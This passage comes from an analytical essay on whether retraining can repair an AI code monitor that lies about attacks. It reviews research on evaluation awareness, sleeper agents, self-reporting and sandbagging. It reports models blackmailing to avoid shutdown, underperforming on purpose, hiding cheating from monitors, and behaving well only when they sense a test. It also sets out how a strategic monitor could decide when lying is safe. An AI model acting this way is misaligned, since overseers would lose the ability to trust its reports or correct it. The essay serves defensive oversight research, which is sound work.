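| 2,400 clearly liberal users, with training steps a tenth of the size | About 5% |

A monitor's lies are quite similar to this, since the monitor reports correctly in most cases and wrongly under certain conditions, and the company wants correct reports in all cases. The researchers compare their experiment to retraining a monitor, because the model only had to choose between two answers. Training on even 16 examples had a large effect, and the effect spread from users who only hinted at their views to users who stated them openly.

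The training examples probably explain part of the difference from *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that the developer did not know the trigger, so their adversarial prompts did not contain it, and the models could satisfy the training by responding only to the real trigger. In the later experiment, the users in the first three rows of the table all gave at least a hint of conservatism, so in those runs the model practiced behaving well with the trigger present.

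Political leanings also come in degrees, so training the model on someone who likes guns can easily affect how it treats someone who calls himself a conservative. But a marker is either present or absent, so there may be no partial version to train on that would help in the same way.

This can't be the whole explanation, because training only on examples with liberal users, which did not contain the trigger, also removed most of the behaviour. That result depended on the size of the training steps, as the last two rows of the table show. Large steps might remove a behaviour that small ones don't. Large steps did little harm here, since the model's score on a broad knowledge test rose slightly, from 53.6% to 54.8%.

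Model size and the type of training probably matter too. In *Sleeper Agents*, models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning generally worked better than reinforcement learning. The later experiment used only fine-tuning on a much smaller model. The researchers had also planted the behaviour with just 300 examples, and whatever made it easy to plant may also have made it easy to remove.

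The company's case resembles the later experiment in that its monitor lied about the fabricated attacks, so those attacks must contain whatever led it to lie. If the lies have a single cause, training on the attacks should address it. But a modern monitor is likely to have far more than 4 billion parameters, and nobody planted its fault. Its lying could have several causes, including some that the 50 attacks don't contain.

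The researchers also did not measure the equivalent of false alarms, and after some of the training the model gave fewer liberal answers to liberal users too. The model often began to describe clearly conservative users as liberal, though the researchers were not very confident in that measurement. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a change in what the model believed about those users. A monitor that improved in a similar way might simply have become more inclined to assume that every attack is a test.

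### Training a model to report its own misbehaviour

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, try to make misbehaviour visible rather than remove it. They gave agents an ordinary task and a hidden side task in 45 simulated environments. They inserted a call to a tool that reports scheming next to every action that served the side task. They then fine-tuned each model on about 400 pairs of these records, so that it habitually called the tool when it misbehaved in secret.

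In 15 other environments, the rate of successful, undetected attacks by GPT-4.1 was 56% without any defence and 6% after the training. The rate fell from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong.

This worked better than a separate monitor of equal ability, even one trained on the same records. The difference was largest for misbehaviour that looks innocent from outside, such as a hidden weakness in a program. The agent doesn't have to infer why it wrote the code, as a monitor does. Lee and colleagues also searched for prompts that would defeat each defence. They found that neither was fully robust, but that the two together were more robust than either alone. The invented company could therefore catch more attacks by training its coding agents to report themselves, as well as by fixing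 the monitor.

In one of their comparisons, ordinary retraining went much too far. A model trained to ignore harmful side tasks also learned to ignore harmless instructions from the developer. It followed 97% of these before the training and 4% afterwards. A monitor could similarly learn to flag everything, which is the reason for putting so many harmless changes in the training set.

The company could in principle use the same technique on its monitor. It would take the 50 false reports, add to each a call to a tool that reports a withheld warning, and fine-tune the monitor on the result. The monitor might then keep approving flaws but report itself each time. Most of the agents in the experiments were following instructions to misbehave, so it is less certain that a monitor with its own reasons to lie would keep reporting itself. The researchers did find that self-reporting carried over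 to a scenario in which a model managing a company's email had a motive to do harm but no instruction to.

OpenAI has also tried having a model give its normal answer and then write a confession, a separate account of whether it did what it should have. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that training rewards the confession only for honesty, and that nothing the model admits reduces its reward for the original answer. A monitor trained this way would therefore lose no reward by admitting that it had approved a flaw.

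Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn this reward, even if the AI judge that grades confessions makes mistakes. If a false confession fools the judge 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge recognises an honest confession more than 50% of the time. An honest confession is usually easy to verify because the model can point to what it did wrong.

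One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing the required word count in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence was that long. The judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers as training went on. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

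It is less clear that the training made the model more honest. OpenAI's researchers looked for confessions that deliberately left something out and found none before or after training, so the model may only have become more thorough. In a test where models have a reason to get questions wrong on purpose, the trained model did worse by the researchers' measure, mostly because it admitted to the wrong answers without saying why it had given them. That would be a problem for the company, which also needs to know why its monitor lied.

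The judge in confession training doesn't need to know the correct answer, so a developer can use the method in all of a model's training and not only on sets of fabricated attacks, as Barak and colleagues point out. The Anthropic team that raised honesty from 27% to 52% also tried to create a separate part of the output in which the model would always be honest, but this worked no better than training it to be honest in general. OpenAI trained its confessions differently, and may get better results by using the idea on a larger scale.

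### Using AI researchers to find the repair

The company's engineers must decide, among other things, how many harmless changes to include and how large the training steps should be. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could make such choices. Five agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each of ten faults, including deception, flattery and making up facts. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

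The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

For example, a model that goes from 40% to 91% has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing some tests and neglecting others. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, an ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be 0%.

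The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not train the small model on text from a stronger one. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one test for each fault from the agents, and ran longer simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception, the agents averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

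About 74% of the methods used the small model's own writing as training material, which supports retraining the monitor on its own correct reports. More training data did not improve the scores. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the company should train the monitor on several unrelated kinds of flaw, even if most of the 50 lies are about databases.

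Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. In this experiment, the researchers also rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness or made the model refuse more harmless requests.

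The researchers identified 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Human engineers who keep retraining a monitor until it passes could make the same mistake without meaning to.

None of the ten faults involved a monitor lying about an attack. The closest was deception, which the study defines as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false, and the model with that fault had only 2 billion parameters. The researchers did not test whether the repairs last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a company that keeps training its monitor after a repair could bring the fault back.

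They chose these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on less measurable problems could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Retraining a monitor involves both measurable and less measurable problems. An automated researcher can easily count how many fabricated attacks the monitor reports, but it has no comparable measure of the monitor's honesty about real ones.

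## Whether retraining teaches the monitor to recognise tests

Suppose the company retrains its monitor on the 50 attacks it lied about, along with their variants and many harmless changes. The engineers then write 500 new attacks in the same way as the first 500, and the monitor's score rises from 88% to 99%. The old monitor would have scored 98% if it had reported every flaw it could name when asked, so the new score is consistent with a complete repair. But the company needs the monitor to report real attacks, and as far as anyone knows, neither the training nor the test contained any.

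### Two monitors with the same score

That score could have come from an honest monitor, which reports every harmful flaw it finds, or from a selective one, which reports flaws only in changes that resemble the engineers' fabricated attacks. The selective monitor treats all other changes as the old monitor did, so it still approves some flaws it has recognised.

A monitor that reports every flaw it finds and one that reports only the flaws it recognises as tests behave the same on the training data. Every known flaw in that data is fabricated, so both monitors report all of them and approve the harmless changes. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and once a monitor makes no errors there is almost nothing left to adjust. Going from 1,000 fabricated attacks to 100,000 would not help if the engineers made them all the same way.

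The harmless copies of the attacks, with safe code in place of the flaw, don't rule out the selective monitor either, because it flags only changes that both have a flaw and look like the engineers' work.

An honest monitor and a selective one would both get a near-perfect score, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If the company thought them equally likely before the test, it should still think so afterwards. The score is evidence only against monitors that still lie about fabricated attacks.

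The old monitor reported 440 of the 500 attacks, so something made it honest most of the time and dishonest in about 50 cases. Retraining could remove the cause of the lies, or it could leave the cause in place and add an exception for anything that looks fabricated, much as training in *Sleeper Agents* tied the bad behaviour more closely to its trigger. The outcome depends largely on which change is easier to make to the old weights. In a March 2026 study of how models reason about grading, OpenAI suggests that adding the exception may sometimes be easier, because a model might only have to adjust its expectation of what a test rewards, which is a smaller change than learning to act from the motives its developer intended.

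### Habit and strategy

A selective monitor may not recognise that it is being tested. If engineers usually plant flaws in the last function of a file and name their variables in the same tidy way, a monitor trained on their work may learn to check the last function of tidy files closely. When a real attacker hides a flaw in the middle of a messy file, the monitor may not look there, or it may approve the flaw out of the same habit it had before retraining.

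Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models in 2025, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of the training examples were chats without tools, and the good behaviour the model learned from them did not carry over well to tasks in which it acted on its own. When the researchers later added descriptions of tools to the same kind of chat, behaviour in the staged scenarios improved noticeably faster, even though the tools were useless for the user's request.

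Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much better when the AI in a scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on the name and on the format of the conversation, which can be explained without assuming that the model was planning anything.

The strategic version requires more of the monitor, which must infer from such clues that somebody will probably check its report, be honest for that reason, and lie when it expects no check. It needs an aim that the lies serve and enough understanding to judge when lying is safe.

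A monitor that misses attacks out of habit can get the same score as one that does so strategically, and let through as many real attacks, but the two respond differently to further training. Varied examples would probably weaken the habit, because they break the link between flaws and the engineers' style. A strategic monitor might learn from them only that the company has more kinds of test than it had assumed. Its failures would also be worse, because it would approve exactly those attacks that served its aim, whereas a monitor acting out of habit fails wherever the code looks unfamiliar, including on many harmless changes and minor flaws.

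### What a score of 99% can hide

Let r be the share of fabricated attacks that the monitor recognises as tests, and h the share of the other fabricated attacks that it reports honestly. (For a monitor with a habit, recognising a test just means responding to features that fabricated attacks share.) If the monitor is always honest when it recognises a test, then

score = r + (1 − r) × h

The company knows the score but not r, and a score of 99% is compatible with almost any value of h.

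| Share of tests recognised (r) | Attacks not recognised, out of 500 | Attacks missed | Honesty on the rest (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 90% | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| 98% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 99% | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The monitor misses five attacks in every row. The rows differ in how many attacks it judged to be real, and so in how often it could have lied.

For real attacks, h is the relevant rate, since a real attacker has no reason to imitate the engineers' style. If the agents attempted ten real attacks, a company that trusted the 99% would expect to catch all ten, but with an h of 50%, about five would get through. If the monitor mistook 20% of real attacks for tests, the result would be somewhat better, because it would report 20% + 80% × 50%, or 60%, of the real attacks.

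The score could have risen from 88% to 99% without the monitor becoming more honest. Suppose the old monitor recognised none of the attacks as tests, so its h was 88%. If retraining left h unchanged but taught the monitor to recognise 92% of the fabricated attacks, the new score would be 92% + 8% × 88%, or about 99%.

A rough estimate of r would not be enough to fix this. Changing r from 98% to 98.5% lowers the calculated h from 50% to 33%. If r is 98%, only ten of the 500 attacks provide any information about h. Even if the company knew which ten they were, five honest reports out of ten would be compatible with an h from about 19% to 81%.

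The formula does not account for how good the monitor is at finding flaws. Some of the five misses may be flaws it cannot detect, in which case h underestimates its honesty. The error could also go the other way, because a monitor that recognises a test could flag the change without finding anything wrong with it, unless the company counts only reports that name the planted flaw.

### What Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it was less aware of tests

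Developers have published much more about evaluation awareness in general models than in monitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, behaved much better than its predecessors in staged scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Its outputs also often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model includes results from two outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute found such remarks in 16.6% of outputs, against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found unambiguous references to being tested 58% of the time, against 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly caused the low deception rates it measured.

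When the institute asked the model outright whether a scenario was a test, it did about as well as earlier models. Anthropic takes this to mean the model may have been able to recognise tests from early in the later stage of its training, and that this recognition then became more prominent.

Anthropic's researchers tried to find out what the model would do without this recognition. They identified directions in its activations that seemed to represent ideas such as fake content, fiction or being tested. They then suppressed one direction at a time while the model worked through 100 scenarios in which it could, for example, delete evidence of its own misconduct.

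With nothing suppressed, the model remarked on being tested in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. The remarks became less frequent whichever direction the researchers suppressed. For some directions misbehaviour stayed at zero, for most others it rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random directions as a control produced no misbehaviour, so the rise was probably not just the result of disturbing the model.

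In terms of the formula, the model scored 100% on these scenarios, but its h may have been as low as 91%. Claude Sonnet 4, the older model, misbehaved in about 11% of them, a score of about 89%. In the worst case, recognising the tests could account for most of the improvement. With only 100 scenarios, the remaining difference, between misbehaviour rates of 9% and 11%, could easily be chance.

Suppression had little or no effect in the other two sets of scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always remarked on the test and never misbehaved. With suppression, it misbehaved in only one or a few, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. In scenarios about financial crimes, suppression caused no misbehaviour. The large effect came from the set that most resembled the scenarios Anthropic had used in training. We would expect this if the two-monitors argument is right,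 but three sets are too few to establish a pattern.

Suppression may also leave some awareness in place, in which case the true h is lower than these results suggest, or weaken the model's ethical reasoning along with its awareness, in which case the true h is higher. In one scenario the model behaved well without mentioning a test, but deleted the incriminating files when the researchers suppressed a direction linked to testing. This suggests that some of its awareness never appeared in what it wrote, so a company cannot estimate r just by counting a monitor's remarks about tests.

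### Whether training on tests caused the awareness

Critics outside Anthropic argued that the company had caused the awareness by training the model on scenarios like its own alignment tests. Anthropic's account partly supports this. The company did not fully understand where the awareness came from, but expected it to be related to having expanded its safety training to cover behaviour similar to what some of the tests measured.

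In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues disclosed that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios built like those staged tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from its training scenarios, it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

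They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in staged scenarios. This lowered misbehaviour on similar tests surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI helps them think it through, worked equally well.

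Those conversations look very different from the tests, so the model could not have improved simply by learning what the tests look like. It also did best on a broader audit. The company could try something similar by training its monitor on conversations about why honest reporting matters and using the fabricated attacks only to test it. Nobody seems to have shown that this would repair a lying monitor, but a good score would be stronger evidence of honesty than one earned after training on the attacks themselves.

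Training on tests cannot be the only cause of test awareness. Hobbhahn (2025) points out in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude Opus 4.5 reached a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's with a different training procedure.

Anthropic does not believe Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone. It found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, though it acknowledges its experiments could have missed some. When the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent.

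A monitor could work in the same way, becoming more conscientious whenever something reminds it that honesty matters. This explanation is much less frightening than strategy, but a real attack disguised as ordinary work contains no such reminder, so the company would still get h on real attacks. Anthropic accepts that even a benign mechanism could lead it to underestimate a model's risk in deployment.

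### Awareness without any training on alignment tests

Leaving alignment tests out of training does not prevent this awareness either. OpenAI examined a stage in the training of its reasoning model o3 in which the model practised difficult tasks for reward, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

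Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in this kind of thinking, since the rise also appeared in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model did not get significantly better at telling tests from real work when the researchers asked it afterwards. As with Sonnet 4.5, the change seems to have been in how often the model thought about tests.

OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario does not describe. In one test, a model that had been told not to use code considered using it anyway, but decided to obey because it reasoned that somebody inspecting the conversation would see the code. OpenAI considers such reasoning undesirable in real work as well as in tests.

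A monitor that metagames only has to judge whether anyone will check its report, not whether the attack is fabricated. For such a monitor, r is the share of attacks where it expects a check. That share could include real attacks in code that people often inspect and leave out real attacks in code that nobody reads.

OpenAI also compared the model at the end of this stage with the version it released after safety training. In one test, the model keeps records for a fictional operation whose values exceed a permitted limit, and its instructions push it strongly towards a goal that gives it a reason to falsify the records. Misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, without thinking about the grader, or it may have learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning. OpenAI could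 not yet tell which had happened, and the invented company would face the same uncertainty if its retrained monitor stopped mentioning tests.

In another test, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will lead its developer to remove some of its abilities and not deploy it. After safety training, the model deliberately did badly in 10.8% of cases, up from 1.7%, and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better, so the formula's assumption that a monitor is honest on tests it recognises could be wrong. A monitor might lie more on tests if it thought a high score would have consequences it wanted to avoid.

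Metagaming also occurs in real use, but at far lower rates than in the tests. OpenAI confirmed it in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures do not show how a model would reason about a real chance to misbehave, because ordinary work rarely contains temptations like those in the tests and the figures come from different models.

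### Training models not to scheme

The company might hope to avoid this problem by teaching the monitor general principles of honesty. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research to do this. The researchers wrote a short set of principles, including never deceiving anyone and reporting any violation, and trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about them before acting. They then measured how often the models committed covert acts, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

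Other researchers independently built the more than 180 test environments to make sure that they differed from the training environments. Covert acts fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Because different people built the tests, these results are better evidence of a general improvement than a monitor's score on new attacks by the engineers who wrote its training examples.

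However, the models became more aware of being tested. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, says some of this training at least doubled that awareness. The researchers had tried to prevent the increase by discarding training examples that showed such awareness, but it happened anyway. The company could likewise delete every mention of tests from its monitor's training data and still find that the monitor recognises tests more often.

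The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour. Removing remarks about being tested made covert acts more frequent, and inserting them made covert acts less frequent. Neither edit accounted for all of the behaviour. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may have been weighing several goals at once, or that some awareness may have remained after the remarks were removed.

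OpenAI also tested the trained models on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of just over half, whereas o3's covert acts fell by 97% in the staged tests. The two reductions are not directly comparable because OpenAI measured them differently, and it does not fully understand why the one in ChatGPT-like conversations was smaller. It names awareness of being tested as one possible factor, which would fit the larger improvement in the less realistic staged tests.

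The most worrying part of OpenAI's account for monitors is its general point that if training makes observable misbehaviour disappear, the model may have stopped scheming or become better at hiding it, and the two look the same from outside.

### Awareness in newer models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, its flagship model of February 2026. According to the results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic again offered a benign explanation, that considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. thezvi says this should not be very hard to check.

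In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any of its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported, but also found "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated this awareness and that checking a model's written reasoning misses anything the model does not write down. The critique claims that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

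In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, and that the model did not always put these into words. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

A developer that retrains a monitor today is therefore likely to start with a model that already recognises many tests. Earlier models might first have had to learn what a test looks like, but a current model may only need to learn to report honestly when it recognises one. That would make the selective monitor easier to produce.

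One proposal is to change how models respond to tests they recognise. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* (2026) trains models to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about how the model behaves in deployment. Such a model should behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. In five cases, fine-tuning on synthetic documents about this kind of cooperation closed 70% to 100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. If this worked on the company's monitor, a high r would do no harm, because the monitor would behave on recognised tests as it does on everything else. But a monitor with hidden aims would have a reason to fake its cooperation, so the company would need other evidence that the training had worked.

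### Conditions that raise the risk

A monitor can learn to recognise tests only from features that most of the fabricated attacks share. The company's 1,000 training examples contain only 50 original ideas, all from the same engineers, so a monitor trained on them could learn to recognise those engineers' work.

Uniformity also helps a strategic monitor become confident that an attack is real, which it must be to lie safely. Real attacks are rare. Suppose the company mixes in 1,000 fabricated attacks for every real one. If nothing distinguishes them, a given attack has about a 0.1% chance of being real. The cautious monitor in the earlier example would lie only if it was more than 90% sure the attack was real, so it would report nearly every attack it found, including the real ones.

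Now suppose that only one in 10,000 fabricated attacks lacks the engineers' tidy style, and that real attacks never have it. An attack without that style would have a 91% probability of being real, and the monitor would lie. If one fabricated attack in 100 lacked the style, the probability would be only 9%, and the monitor would report the flaw. A real monitor would not know these rates exactly, but the example shows how much the company gains from making even a small share of its attacks harder to recognise.

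A monitor that passes the tests after one round of retraining deserves more trust than one that needs five. Suppose half of all lying monitors have a simple fault that each round has an 80% chance of removing. The other half lie strategically. Retraining never makes them honest, but each round has a 20% chance of teaching them to recognise the tests well enough to pass.

In an example with invented percentages, 80% of the monitors that pass after the first round of retraining are honest. The share falls to 50% among those that first pass after the second round, 20% after the third, and below 2% by the fifth. Monitors with simple faults mostly pass early, so one that keeps failing probably doesn't have a simple fault. Even with different percentages, the share of honest monitors would fall with each round whenever retraining repairs simple faults faster than it teaches strategic monitors to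 pass.

OpenAI describes a similar danger on a larger scale. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests, then try to improve their models' scores on those tests. The process could keep selecting for models that can tell when somebody is watching.

**A monitor that lied strategically.** If the old monitor lied only when it expected nobody to check, it could already tell some tests from real attacks. Suppose it recognised 60% of the original 500 attacks as tests. To score 88%, it must have reported 70% of the others, since 60% + 40% × 70% = 88%. Retraining that raised r to 97% and changed nothing else would bring the score to 99%, but the monitor would still lie about 30% of the attacks it took to be real.

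A careless or lenient monitor has no such head start and gains nothing by recognising tests. So the checks the company ran before retraining are its best guide to what the new score means. If the monitor used to approve flaws because it trusted a certain kind of comment, and one round of training on varied attacks stopped this, retraining may well have fixed the problem. But if its approvals depended on what would happen to the model that wrote the code, even a score of 99% should do very little to restore the company's trust.

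## Testing a retrained monitor again

The second batch of 500 attacks could not distinguish an honest monitor from a selective one, because the same engineers had written both the attacks and the training examples. To learn more, the company needs a sealed test set, meaning fabricated attacks that nobody uses for training or for choosing how to train.

### Who writes the sealed tests

People who had no part in the retraining should write the tests, perhaps on a separate team or at an outside organisation. They also need to create attacks differently from the engineers, because if they too add flaws to ordinary changes by hand, their attacks may look much the same.

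The company's own code history is a good source of test cases. Programmers sometimes discover a security flaw months after adding it by accident, and the change that added it is real work with a flaw the test writers already know about. But a monitor might report accidents honestly and still lie about sabotage, so the test writers also need deliberate attacks. They could give a coding agent a whole task with a hidden harmful aim and use the change it produces.

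Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar separation. When an audit or the monitoring of real use reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a small, fixed test that recreates the problem and tries remedies on it. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source. Anthropic doesn't train against the audits and monitoring or use them to adjust a remedy. In the invented company's case, the engineers could build the small, fixed test from the 50 lies and leave the sealed set unused until they had finished.

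The company should store the sealed tests where its agents cannot read them. It can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in each file so that a developer can find and remove the file if it ends up in training data. Anthropic uses these strings to keep public test sets out of its training.

### How many tests the company needs

If a monitor lies about a share p of the attacks it takes to be real, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a single lie is

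(1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor lies in 1% of tests, the chance of seeing no lies in 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the company runs 300 tests and finds no lies, it can be 95% confident that the lie rate is below 1%. More generally, if it finds no lies in n tests, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Only attacks that the monitor doesn't recognise as tests count towards n, because a selective monitor would report the others anyway.

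| Share of tests recognised | Tests needed to put the lie rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 300 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 98% | 15,000 |

If the company underestimates the share of tests that the monitor recognises, it will run too few. For example, if it assumes 90% and runs 3,000 tests, but the monitor recognises 98%, only 60 tests count and the lie rate could be as high as 5%.

The tests must also be independent. Ten versions each of 30 attacks may count as only 30 tests, so the limit would be about 10%. The limit also applies to the mixture of attacks as a whole, not to each type. If only 30 of 300 unrecognised tests involve attacks as serious as stealing the model's weights, a monitor could lie about up to 10% of such attacks and still have a reasonable chance of passing.

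The count should also exclude attacks whose flaws the monitor cannot find. If the company confirms one lie, it needs about 475 unrecognised tests instead of 300 to keep the limit at 1%. Even at a 1% lie rate, the monitor would have almost a 10% chance of lying about at least one of ten real attacks, and it could miss others honestly.

### How each look uses up the set

A monitor with a lie rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 unrecognised tests. If the company retrains the monitor ten times, tries each version on the set, and all ten still lie at that rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. To bring that chance back to 5%, the company would need about 530 unrecognised tests.

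That correction works only if the engineers see nothing but pass-or-fail verdicts. If they adjust the training after reading the attacks a version lied about, the company should treat that set of attacks as practice material and have someone write a new one.

Anthropic has measured the effect of feedback in a different setting. It took records of cheating that its training monitors reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitors would be less likely to notice the cheating. With one attempt, none of the rewritten records fell below the level at which Anthropic would have treated the cheating as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% did. Engineers who keep adjusting a monitor's training after reading its test results have a similar advantage, even if they don't intend to cheat.

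### Estimating how many tests the monitor recognises

The company could count how often the monitor remarks that it is being tested, but the monitor may notice a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in staged scenarios. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. When the researchers asked directly, however, Opus 4.5 was at least as good as Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use, and slightly better in some settings.

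GPT-5 never mentioned a test in these scenarios. The researchers could not read its reasoning, and it generally wrote less while it worked, so the lack of any mention is even weaker evidence that it did not suspect a test.

Asking the monitor directly gives a better estimate. The company can show it pairs of changes, each with one fabricated attack and one real change that turned out to contain a comparable flaw, and ask which is the fabricated one. If the monitor recognises a share r of the fabrications for certain and guesses on the rest, its accuracy should be

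accuracy = r + (1 − r) ÷ 2

which gives r = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 95% would mean that it recognises about 90% of the tests. At 62% accuracy it would recognise about 24%, and the company would need only about 395 tests.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Comparing two changes side by side is easier than noticing a fake during ordinary work, so the monitor may recognise fewer tests on the job. But the monitor might also guess badly on purpose so that its developer trusts the tests, which would make the estimate too low. To guard against this, the company could train a copy of the monitor on labelled pairs and see how well it learns to tell them apart. The copy might pick up clues that the original never used, but if it does little better than chance on new pairs, the original probably recognises few of the tests.

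Accuracy well below 50% would be odd, because a model that reliably picks the wrong change can tell the two kinds apart. The test still works on a strategic monitor that mistakes fabricated attacks for real ones, since it will lie when it thinks lying is safe. A monitor acting out of habit might still respond to features the fabrications share.

### How AISI made its tests more realistic

The institute wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model plays the user and invents the responses of any software the tested model calls. Without enough guidance, the simulating model gave the tested model suspiciously convenient tools, wrote obviously fake software responses, or behaved unlike a real user. The researchers therefore inspected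 the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends in real use. They copied its tools and its way of managing long conversations, and wrote detailed instructions to match.

To measure the improvement, the researchers compared their simulation with records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code. A language model summarised each record as a task, and the researchers ran those tasks in the simulation. Because the real and simulated records involved the same tasks, a model could tell them apart only by unrealistic details in the simulated environment.

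The researchers then showed models one real record and one simulated record and asked which came from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the real records came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated records of its own work, so Opus 4.5 may partly have been distinguishing its own writing from Sonnet 4.5's.

The sabotage scenarios were harder to make realistic. Sonnet 4.5 judged the institute's version less test-like than the original Petri version 74% of the time, but every model in this part of the study still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work. In their explanations, the models often noted that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

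Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An AI judge flagged a few records, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it, and that their tests could miss this.

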